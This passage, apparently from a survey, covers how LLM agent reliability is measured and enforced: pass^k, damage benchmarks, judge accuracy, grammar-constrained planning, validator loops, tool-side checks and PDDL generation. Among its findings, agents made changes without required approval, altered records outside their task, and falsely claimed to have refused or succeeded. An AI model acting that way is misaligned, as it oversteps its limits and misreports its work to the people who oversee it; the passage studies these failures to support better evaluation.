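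Cao and colleagues manually checked all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged and agreed with about 94% to 95% of its verdicts. The judge therefore rarely raised false alarms in that domain, but the check did not measure how many violations it missed. The method also counts every violation equally, so an inaccurate explanation of a fare rule disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does.

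*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of 58 runs with a perfect score, 48 contained at least one procedural violation. The same caution applies to this count, because one common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the test's rules but may have had no effect on the customer.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that checks of the final state also leave out efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, used a program to score the validity and length of plans for easy workflow problems. The best of nine open models found a valid plan for 86% of the solvable problems but a shortest plan for only 69%.

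### Why one successful run isn't enough

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent can repeat a success, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their runs. Agent A has a 90% chance of succeeding on each task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

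| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 1.00 | 0.90 |

Agent A is better for writing code when tests can pick out a good attempt, because at least one of its eight attempts will almost certainly work. For address changes, B is safer because the shop can find out which requests it fails on and send them to a person, whereas A could fail on any request.

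To estimate pass^k, a researcher runs each task n times and counts the successes c. The estimate for one task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in three of four runs, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5.

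In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single run, but only about 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time, so much of its success came from tasks it could solve reliably. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's pass^4 on retail tasks (its rate of success in all four runs) fell from 58% to 24% when every run also had to be free of procedural violations.

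Newer models show the same pattern on harder work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces 507 business tasks, such as updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. Programs check the final database for wrong, missing and extra changes. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

| Model | Average success | All 20 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
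| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Qwen by 15 points in average success but by 37 points in the share of tasks completed every time. Qwen solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so it could do most of them, but not reliably.

Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by their main visible problem. In about 80% of them, on average, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup, and some agents carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed the database successfully but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. Many failed runs ended normally after valid calls, so counting valid calls or plausible replies would not have revealed these failures.

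### Damage that appears only in some runs

An agent that fails to change the address on an order may leave the order unchanged or send another customer's parcel to the wrong house. A success rate counts these outcomes equally. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured damage separately with AgentRelBench, a test built on simulated databases for customer service and IT support.

AgentRelBench copies the database before and after each run and compares the copies. A program counts a run as damaging if the agent made an irreversible change outside its task. Such changes include deletions, sent messages, and changes made without a required approval, because changing a record back can't supply the missing approval. The scoring doesn't use a language model.

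Khurdi ran nine models from six families 2,128 times in total. In the main task, an agent must stop until a review board approves a change to a computer system. All six families broke this rule at least once, but no model caused damage in every run of any task.

An occasional failure is easy to miss. If a model causes damage in a share p of its runs on a task, then:

chance that k runs all look clean = (1 − p)^k

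In the development pool, which Khurdi used while building the test, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage. On average, a single run of one of these combinations looked clean 80% of the time. For the models held back for the final test, the figure was 57.5%, but it came from five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance.

Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, caused damage on only one of the 20 tasks, compared with seven for Llama 3.1 8B. It caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of that task, so a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time. A tester would need 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

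As in the GAP benchmark, models sometimes said they had refused while taking the forbidden action. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 12 of 16 runs of the main task, making the unapproved change each time. The behaviour was largely specific to Llama. GPT-OSS 120B never did it in its 12 damaging runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 did it in one of four. Khurdi had expected the behaviour to be general but withdrew that claim under criteria fixed before the final tests.

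Even database checks missed most of the damage when they tested only for the goal. The three models in the final test caused damage in 20 runs of the main task, and the simulator's original success checks passed 18 of those runs. The checks covered the columns named in the task, but the agents had altered other fields, such as descriptions and closing notes. In the shop, a check of order 48213 alone would miss a hold on order 48231.

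Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage in some runs but not all, so these rates don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. They also don't measure the extent of the damage. In one run, Mistral Small reassigned 189 customer cases that were outside its task, and this still counted as "low" on the severity scale.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured reliability more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapting ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and GAIA, using twelve metrics in four dimensions.

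| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar results, steps and costs | Still low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones |
| Robustness | How far accuracy falls after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded requests | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence reflects its actual success | Confidence matched average success better, but didn't always separate successes from failures |
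| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the results are | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem |

Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

The study measures consistency of results by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Agent A, with its 90% chance of success on every task, would average 0.64, and agent B would average 1. An agent that always failed every task would also average 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

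The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions, and weighting them equally was a choice. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. They ran the agents in only one way on each benchmark. They also used a language model to judge safety, so the safety results have the same weaknesses as those from other model judges.

### When the state check is wrong

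Programs that check states can also contain errors. Cuadron and colleagues found faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong expected answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore based their main results on the other 26 tasks and compared them with results on all 50.

Accuracy was higher on the 26 sound tasks, and the agents' confidence matched their success much better. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Repeating a faulty task doesn't expose the fault, because a good agent may fail it every time and seem to have a stable weakness.

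Cao and colleagues found other problems in τ-bench. In some tasks, the database check rejected a legitimate alternative solution that a check of the agent's messages accepted. In some runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not act. Some of these runs still counted as successes.

Many goals have no single correct final state. A program can check that a research report exists, but not whether it answers the question well. Even for tasks with a definite result, writing a separate check for each can take too much work. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses a model judge because its tasks on computer screens were too varied for individual state checks.

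Model judges are also useful for finding why a run failed. A database comparison can show that an order still has its old address, but not which of the agent's 30 steps caused the problem. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, gave each judge a different job, such as checking tool calls or whether the agent had followed its plan. On 59 test runs by a research agent, the judges together identified 267 of the 281 errors that people had labelled and gave the right location for 241. A single general judge identified 154.

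These figures measure how many known errors the judges found but don't count their false alarms. The plan-quality judge, which was the least precise, found two thirds of the 15 planning errors, but only 37% of its flags were correct. Jia and colleagues' judges can therefore help a developer decide where to look in a failed run, but the developer still has to check whether a flagged plan was bad.

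## Methods that control plans and tool calls directly

If a program can recognise a broken plan, developers can use its rules not only to score plans but also to limit the model's choices, send a plan back before anything runs, reject a bad tool call, or reward good plans during training. In each case somebody has to describe exactly what is allowed, and a mistake in that description affects every plan it controls.

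### Choosing only among allowed steps

Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break a schema. Formal-LLM (Li et al., 2024) does something similar with whole steps of a plan. Its tools process images and text, and the main rule is that every tool must receive the type of data it accepts.

The developer first writes this rule as a grammar, which lists the ways to obtain each type of data. In simplified form:

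```
image → image_tool(image)  or  text_to_image(text)
text  → image_to_text(image)  or  text_tool(text)
        or  visual_question(image, text)  or  text_question(text, text)
```

The first line means that an image can come from an image tool, such as one that adds colour, or from a text-to-image generator. For each task, the developer adds the types of the final output and the input.

Software then converts the grammar into a pushdown automaton, an automaton with a stack that lists the data the plan still needs. The automaton always handles the top item first. It needs the stack because some tools take two inputs, such as an image and text. While the model plans how to get the image, the automaton must keep track of the text that is still needed.

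The model builds the plan backwards, from output to input. At each step, the software sends it the task, the progress so far and a numbered list of allowed options, and the model replies with a number. Developers therefore don't need access to token probabilities.

In one example, the user has blurry greyscale photos and wants the names of the objects in them. The input is an image and the output is text.

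| Still needed, top item first | Model's choice |
|---|---|
| Text | Visual question answering, which needs an image and a text |
| Image, text | Colorization, which needs an image |
| Image, text | The input photo |
| Text | Image classification, which needs an image |
| Image | The input photo |
| Nothing | The plan is complete |

Li and colleagues write this plan as e₁a₁ib₁i, with one letter for each choice. When the plan runs, the classifier labels the photo, another tool colours it, and the question-answering tool receives the coloured photo and the label.

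A plan could go on forever, for example by repeatedly summarising a summary, so Li and colleagues let the model use each tool only once. This creates dead ends. Suppose the input is a text, the output must be an image, and the model chooses the text-to-image generator as the last step. If it then chooses visual question answering to supply the generator's text, the plan needs another image, but the model has already used the only tool that can make one from text. The software goes back to the most recent step with an untried option, removes the option that failed and has the model choose again. This search always finds a plan that fits the grammar if one exists.

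### What the automaton guaranteed

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the percentage of valid plans on OpenAGI, a set of image and text tasks.

| Model | No examples | With examples | With the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53% | 76% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 71% | 100% |
| Claude 2 | 29% | 47% | 100% |

The plans did not always produce better results. On tasks that output text, Li and colleagues scored each result by its similarity to a reference text. GPT-4 scored 0.51 with the automaton and 0.63 with examples alone. The automaton prompts contained no examples, so the examples may have shown GPT-4 which of the possible plans work well. Averaged over all tasks, GPT-4 scored slightly higher with the automaton, 0.49 to 0.47. The automaton helped most clearly on tasks that required a tool with two inputs, where GPT-4 scored 0.29 with it and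 zero without it.

"Valid" in this test means only that the data types match, which is a much weaker requirement than reaching the goal. The grammar accepts the plan in the example even though it colours a blurry photo without sharpening it and gives a label, such as "bicycle", to a tool that expects a question.

The grammar also does not cover argument values or facts about the outside world. In the shop, an automaton could force the agent to call hold_order before change_address, but it would still accept another customer's order number. It would also not account for a hold that a warehouse worker had already placed on the order.

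Developers can encode a task's rules as well as data types. For a daily schedule, Li and colleagues built an automaton that tracked the hour and the remaining meals. GPT-4 alone scheduled homework until 23:00 despite a limit of 20:00, but with the automaton it scheduled the homework to end on time. The more rules a task has, though, the easier it is to leave some out. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under budgets and other constraints, the automaton raised the share of GPT-4's plans that met every constraint from 0.6% to only 9.2%. The plans followed the automaton but could still break rules that it didn't include.

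### Checking a plan and sending it back

Developers can also let the model write a whole plan freely and check it afterwards. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a general form of this loop in 2024 under the name LLM-Modulo:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. A set of checkers examines it. Some, such as the validator VAL, test whether it is correct. Others, which may be language models, judge matters of style.
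3. If a correctness checker rejects the plan, software puts the objections into a new prompt, and the model revises the plan.
4. The loop ends when every correctness checker accepts the plan or the budget runs out.

Every plan the loop returns satisfies the checkers' rules, however unreliable the model is. But the loop may return no plan, because the model may never propose one that passes. With VAL as the checker, language models solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds, and 70% of tasks in a logistics domain. When the Blocksworld actions and objects had misleading names, the success rate was only about 10%.

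Kambhampati and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could do the checking itself when colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. The loop did worse than a single attempt because GPT-4 failed to recognise correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones.

### How much the feedback should contain

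A validator can return anything from "try again" to a list of permitted alternatives. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared several kinds of feedback in 50 small text-adventure games. The model had four attempts to write a plan of up to four commands for a two-step quest. In one game, the plan "go east, open chest, take spork" failed because the chest was already open.

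| Feedback after a failed plan | Solved by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Solved by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 28% | 16% |
| The position of the bad command and the command itself | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus up to 12 allowed commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, plus up to 12 allowed commands, in named JSON fields | 72% | 58% |

Giving the position of the bad command helped little, partly because the original message already contained the command's number. The improvement came mainly from the list of allowed commands, and the list's format hardly mattered. In a smaller test, allowing eight attempts instead of four solved no more games when the model saw only the error message.

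These games suit the method well. When a quest needs only two right commands, a list of 12 options probably includes the next one, so the game supplies part of the plan. The shop's software could do the same by adding "hold_order is available" to the error message the agent gets when it calls change_address too early. In a longer task, many allowed actions don't advance the task, so such a list would probably help less.

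*Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) found a smaller benefit in visual planning puzzles. Models shown pictures of the fault fixed it in 175 of 417 first revisions, compared with 70 when they started again. But 132 of the 175 revised plans then failed somewhere else. With a limit of 40,000 tokens per puzzle, fresh attempts solved 40.6% of the puzzles and revisions with visual feedback solved 39.1%, a difference too small to be reliable. Feedback loops therefore need to be compared with plain retries under the same token limit, which many demonstrations don't do.

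The corrections can also go into the prompt permanently. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, ran a model on practice problems and used a simulator to find the first illegal move in each plan. They then added the correct answer for that one step to the prompt, such as that only north and south are open from a given maze cell. After 60 practice problems, 89% of DeepSeek V3's plans for an 8×8 grid were executable, and all of these reached the goal. With the best alternative, 59% were executable. The corrections took up about 2,000 characters, whereas 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems gave a success rate of only 9%.

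Corrections to single steps do less to improve the overall plan. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, 46% of the plans were executable but only 20% reached the goal. A correction can show that a push is legal without showing that the box will be stuck in a corner three moves later.

The quality of the corrections also matters. In a maze test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of executable plans fell from 57% to 36% when half of the corrections were randomly wrong, and to 35% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the corrections in place of the simulator. No checker runs once the prompt is finished, so the method takes little compute to use but guarantees nothing about a new plan.

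### Checks inside the tools

Developers can build the rules into the tools, so that the software rejects an illegal step as soon as the model proposes it. In *Authoring for Living Worlds*, Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) tried this for scenarios with several characters, which a game engine runs in a simulated world based on the video game GTA San Andreas. Every action depends on the state left by earlier ones. For example, a character must sit down at a desk with a laptop and open the laptop before typing on it.

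Their first system used GPT-5 in six stages, from a story concept to detailed scenes. The prompts contained the rules, and the software retried a stage up to three times if it failed to return usable data. GPT-5 wrote coherent stories in 50 attempts and completed 45 scenarios, but the engine could run none of them. In 21 scenarios, a character who was already seated sat down again. Eight contained slightly wrong action names, such as "LookAtWatch" for "LookAtTheWatch", and in five, a character put down an object without having picked it up. Some scenes needed laptops in a living room that had none.

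The second system used Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, with more than 30 tools that checked every operation against the state of the world. In each round, the software showed the agent where every character was, whether they were sitting or standing, and what they were holding. It then offered only the actions that could come next. Steps stayed in a buffer until the agent committed them, so it could discard a bad idea before it took effect. Of 25 scenarios, 20 ran to the end, and the other five failed because the engine crashed or stalled.

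Cudlenco and colleagues conclude that moving the constraints from the prompt into the tools was the decisive change. Model strength can't explain the result, since the weaker model did better. But the second system also looked up the available places and actions page by page, and it saw the current state in every round. Its stories came from descriptions of existing scenarios that suited the engine, whereas GPT-5 had to invent its own. This difference may have mattered a great deal, because GPT-5's scenes required combinations of places and objects that were unavailable in the world.

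GPT-5 also never received feedback from a validator that simulated the world. The study therefore shows that prompt rules were not enough, but it doesn't compare checks in the tools with a generate-and-check loop. Cudlenco and colleagues argue that such a loop would work poorly because repairing one step changes the state for every later step.

With tool checks, a model may still attempt forbidden calls, but rejected calls change nothing. The checks guarantee that each accepted step follows the rules, but not that the steps together achieve what the user wanted. In the shop example, the tools would let the agent find an order, put it on hold, change it, and then stop without releasing it. A developer could add a rule that the agent can't end its run until it has released every order it put on hold.

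Cudlenco and colleagues measured faithfulness to the story separately. They compared the events in the 20 working scenarios with those in the originals, using a score that penalises both missing and added events. The agent's scenarios averaged 0.83 out of 1, and randomly chosen scenarios of the same kind averaged 0.55.

### Training on the results of execution

The methods so far don't change the model's weights. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) tests training the model with a validator's verdict as a reward. The model writes several plans for the same problem, the validator VAL checks them, and training makes the plans with above-average rewards more likely. The table applies the paper's rewards to three plans in the shop.

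| Plan | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| find, hold, change, release | Valid | +1 |
| find, hold, change | Executable but misses the goal | +0.1 |
| find, change, hold, release | Breaks a precondition | −0.1 |

The average reward is 0.33, so training makes the valid plan more likely and the other two less likely. An unreadable plan earns 0, slightly more than a readable plan with a broken precondition, so training would slightly favor unreadable plans when the model can't solve a problem.

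Belcamino and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate plans in ten domains, using 40,000 examples. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains and for none of the problems in two unfamiliar domains. With rewards from VAL, a partly trained version reached its plateau in about half as many passes through the data, but it still solved no problems in the unfamiliar domains. Much larger models may generalise better.

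Training can also build on other controls. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-13B with rewards based on how well its plans performed when run. Without the automaton, more than half of its plans were invalid and provided little information for training, and its average score was 0.31. The automaton alone raised the score to 0.45, and adding training raised it to 0.54.

A reward for the whole plan doesn't show which steps were good or bad. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used a classical planner to grade individual steps. Suppose the shop also has a cancel_order function, and a cancellation can't be reversed. While the order is on hold with the old address, their five grades would apply as follows.

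| Next action | Grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| hold_order | Not executable, because the order is already on hold | 0 |
| cancel_order | Dead end | 0.25 |
| release_order | Backtracking, because the agent must put the order on hold again | 0.5 |
| change_address to the wrong house | Suboptimal | 0.75 |
| change_address to 9 Mill Lane | Optimal | 1 |

The grades measure progress towards the goal in the formal model, not harm. Entering the wrong address earns 0.75 because the agent can still correct it before releasing the order.

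In this way, Pisano and Navigli graded nearly a million steps on ordinary processors, without human labels. They used the data to train models that find the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. Adding the planning data to an existing collection of graded mathematics raised one model's score from 25.7 to 80.7 out of 100 on a planning domain missing from the training data. It also raised the model's average across science, medicine and logic from 27.6 to 33.5. These models judge steps written by others, so the results don't show that an agent trained with their help would act better.

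### Why checkable plans are easier to improve

These experiments support an argument that agents should be easier to improve than writers, because a program can check a plan but can't grade an apology for sincerity. A validator returns the same result every time, takes very little compute and can identify the first fault, so developers can use one program to filter plans, give feedback, compute rewards and produce training data.

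Written mathematics is harder to grade step by step than a formal plan, even though it has right answers. Human annotators for one widely used collection of mathematical reasoning qualified by agreeing with reference labels at least 75% of the time, according to Pisano and Navigli.

The advantage disappears for anything the checker doesn't test. In a side experiment by Ray and Goyal, Qwen's first answers to 15 programming tasks all passed the one test the validator could run, but one program failed the hidden tests.

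When an agent task has no exact checker, as with compiling a market report, developers often use a language model to check the work. In *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026), language models derive constraints from the task description and check every step against them. If a step fails too often, the system accepts an ordinary model answer so the plan can continue. The checks may catch mistakes, but they can't guarantee that a finished plan satisfies even the system's own constraints.

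Ma and colleagues use a separate auditor, which has better evidence because it inspects files and screens directly. If the auditor changes anything relevant, the software records a violation and the manager can't use the auditor's report to mark work as complete. On 34 desktop tasks, this system raised Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate from 20.0% to 34.3%. But a language model still decides whether the files and screens meet the requirements.

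The argument therefore applies more to checkable tasks than to agents in general. A simple word count can confirm that an essay is exactly 200 words long, but there is no comparable test of whether an agent's market report is useful.

### Who writes the model of the world

The main objection to these methods is that somebody must first describe the system's actions, preconditions and effects correctly. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledged that writing a verifier or simulator can take substantial work, but suggested that an expert could write the description once per domain with a language model's help and reuse it for every later plan.

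Researchers have since tried to do without the expert. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a description of a task in ordinary language that named the actions but not their preconditions or effects. The agent wrote the PDDL files, tested them with VAL and a planner, and revised them as needed. Another language model reviewed the resulting plan against the original description. The final plan then had to work in a simulator that the agent had never seen.

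The table gives the results for 106 problems in four domains, all with DeepSeek v4 Flash.

| Method | Solved | Average tokens read | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 89.6% | 173,000 | 33,000 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan reviewer | 68.9% | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no PDDL | 74.5% | 2,500 | 7,400 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier PDDL generator | 45.3% | 150,000 | 44,000 |

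PDDLCoder failed on 11 problems. In two cases the planner found no plan, which made the failure visible. In the other nine, it found a plan that was valid under the generated files but failed in the simulator. A validator using the same files would have approved all nine.

Without the reviewer, there were 28 such plans instead of nine, and PDDLCoder did worse than the same model planning without PDDL. In one domain, the reviewer noticed plans that moved a ring from underneath another ring. Much of the formal model's accuracy therefore came from an informal check by a language model.

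The results also depended heavily on the model. Gemma 4 31B solved 61% of the problems, gpt-oss-120b 53%, and Llama 4 Scout none. Laule and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

In a simpler version of the task, the rules already exist in PDDL and the model only has to describe the objects, the start state and the goal. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 13 domains. Without extra training, 76.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's files had correct syntax, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of those. A typical unsolvable file left out the road between two places, so no truck could move.

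Fine-tuning raised these rates to 85.7% and 80.1%, so the share of all files that a planner could solve rose from about 7% to 69%. Adding a loop that returned the planner's error messages barely changed this share. These are small models. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeed at such translation nearly every time in most classical settings.

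A missing road makes a problem unsolvable, so the error shows up when the planner fails to find a plan. A missing precondition is more dangerous, because the planner may return a plan that the real system rejects. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) tests generated rules with plans already known to work. If the plan validator VAL rejects one of these plans, the rules must be wrong, so the model receives the error message and revises them.

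The shop could run this test with its records of successful address changes. The test would catch a rule that is too strict or an effect that is missing. It would not reveal whether the generated rules mistakenly allowed address changes on pending orders, because the sequence "find, hold, change, release" would still pass. To find that mistake, the shop would also need records of calls that its software had rejected.

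Automatic formalization reduces the work the objection is about, but it moves some errors from the plan to the model of the world. A wrong rule in that model can spoil every plan that depends on it until an expert corrects it, though a single correction applies to all later plans.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and automaton | Every finished plan follows the grammar | One model call per choice, plus backtracking | The rules, written as a grammar |
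| Generate-and-check loop | Every accepted plan is valid under the validator's rules, but there may be none | Repeated attempts | Preconditions, effects, start state and goal |
| Checks inside the tools | Every accepted step follows the tools' rules | Building and maintaining the tools | The rules for each action, and access to the current state |
| Corrections in the prompt | None | Practice runs and a longer prompt | Practice problems and a source of correct answers |
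| Training on execution results | None | Computing power | A checker and many practice problems |
| Generated PDDL with a planner | The plan is valid under the generated rules, which may be wrong | Many tokens per problem | A good description of the system, and ideally plans known to work |

For the address change, checks inside the tools are probably the best starting point. The shop's software already enforces the order of the calls, and it reads the current status even if a warehouse worker has changed it. A validator is more useful when a plan contains a step that nobody can undo, because the agent can't safely learn from a mistake there. Training can reduce rejected calls, but it doesn't replace a check at run time, since about one in six plans by Belcamino and colleagues' model was invalid even in familiar domains.
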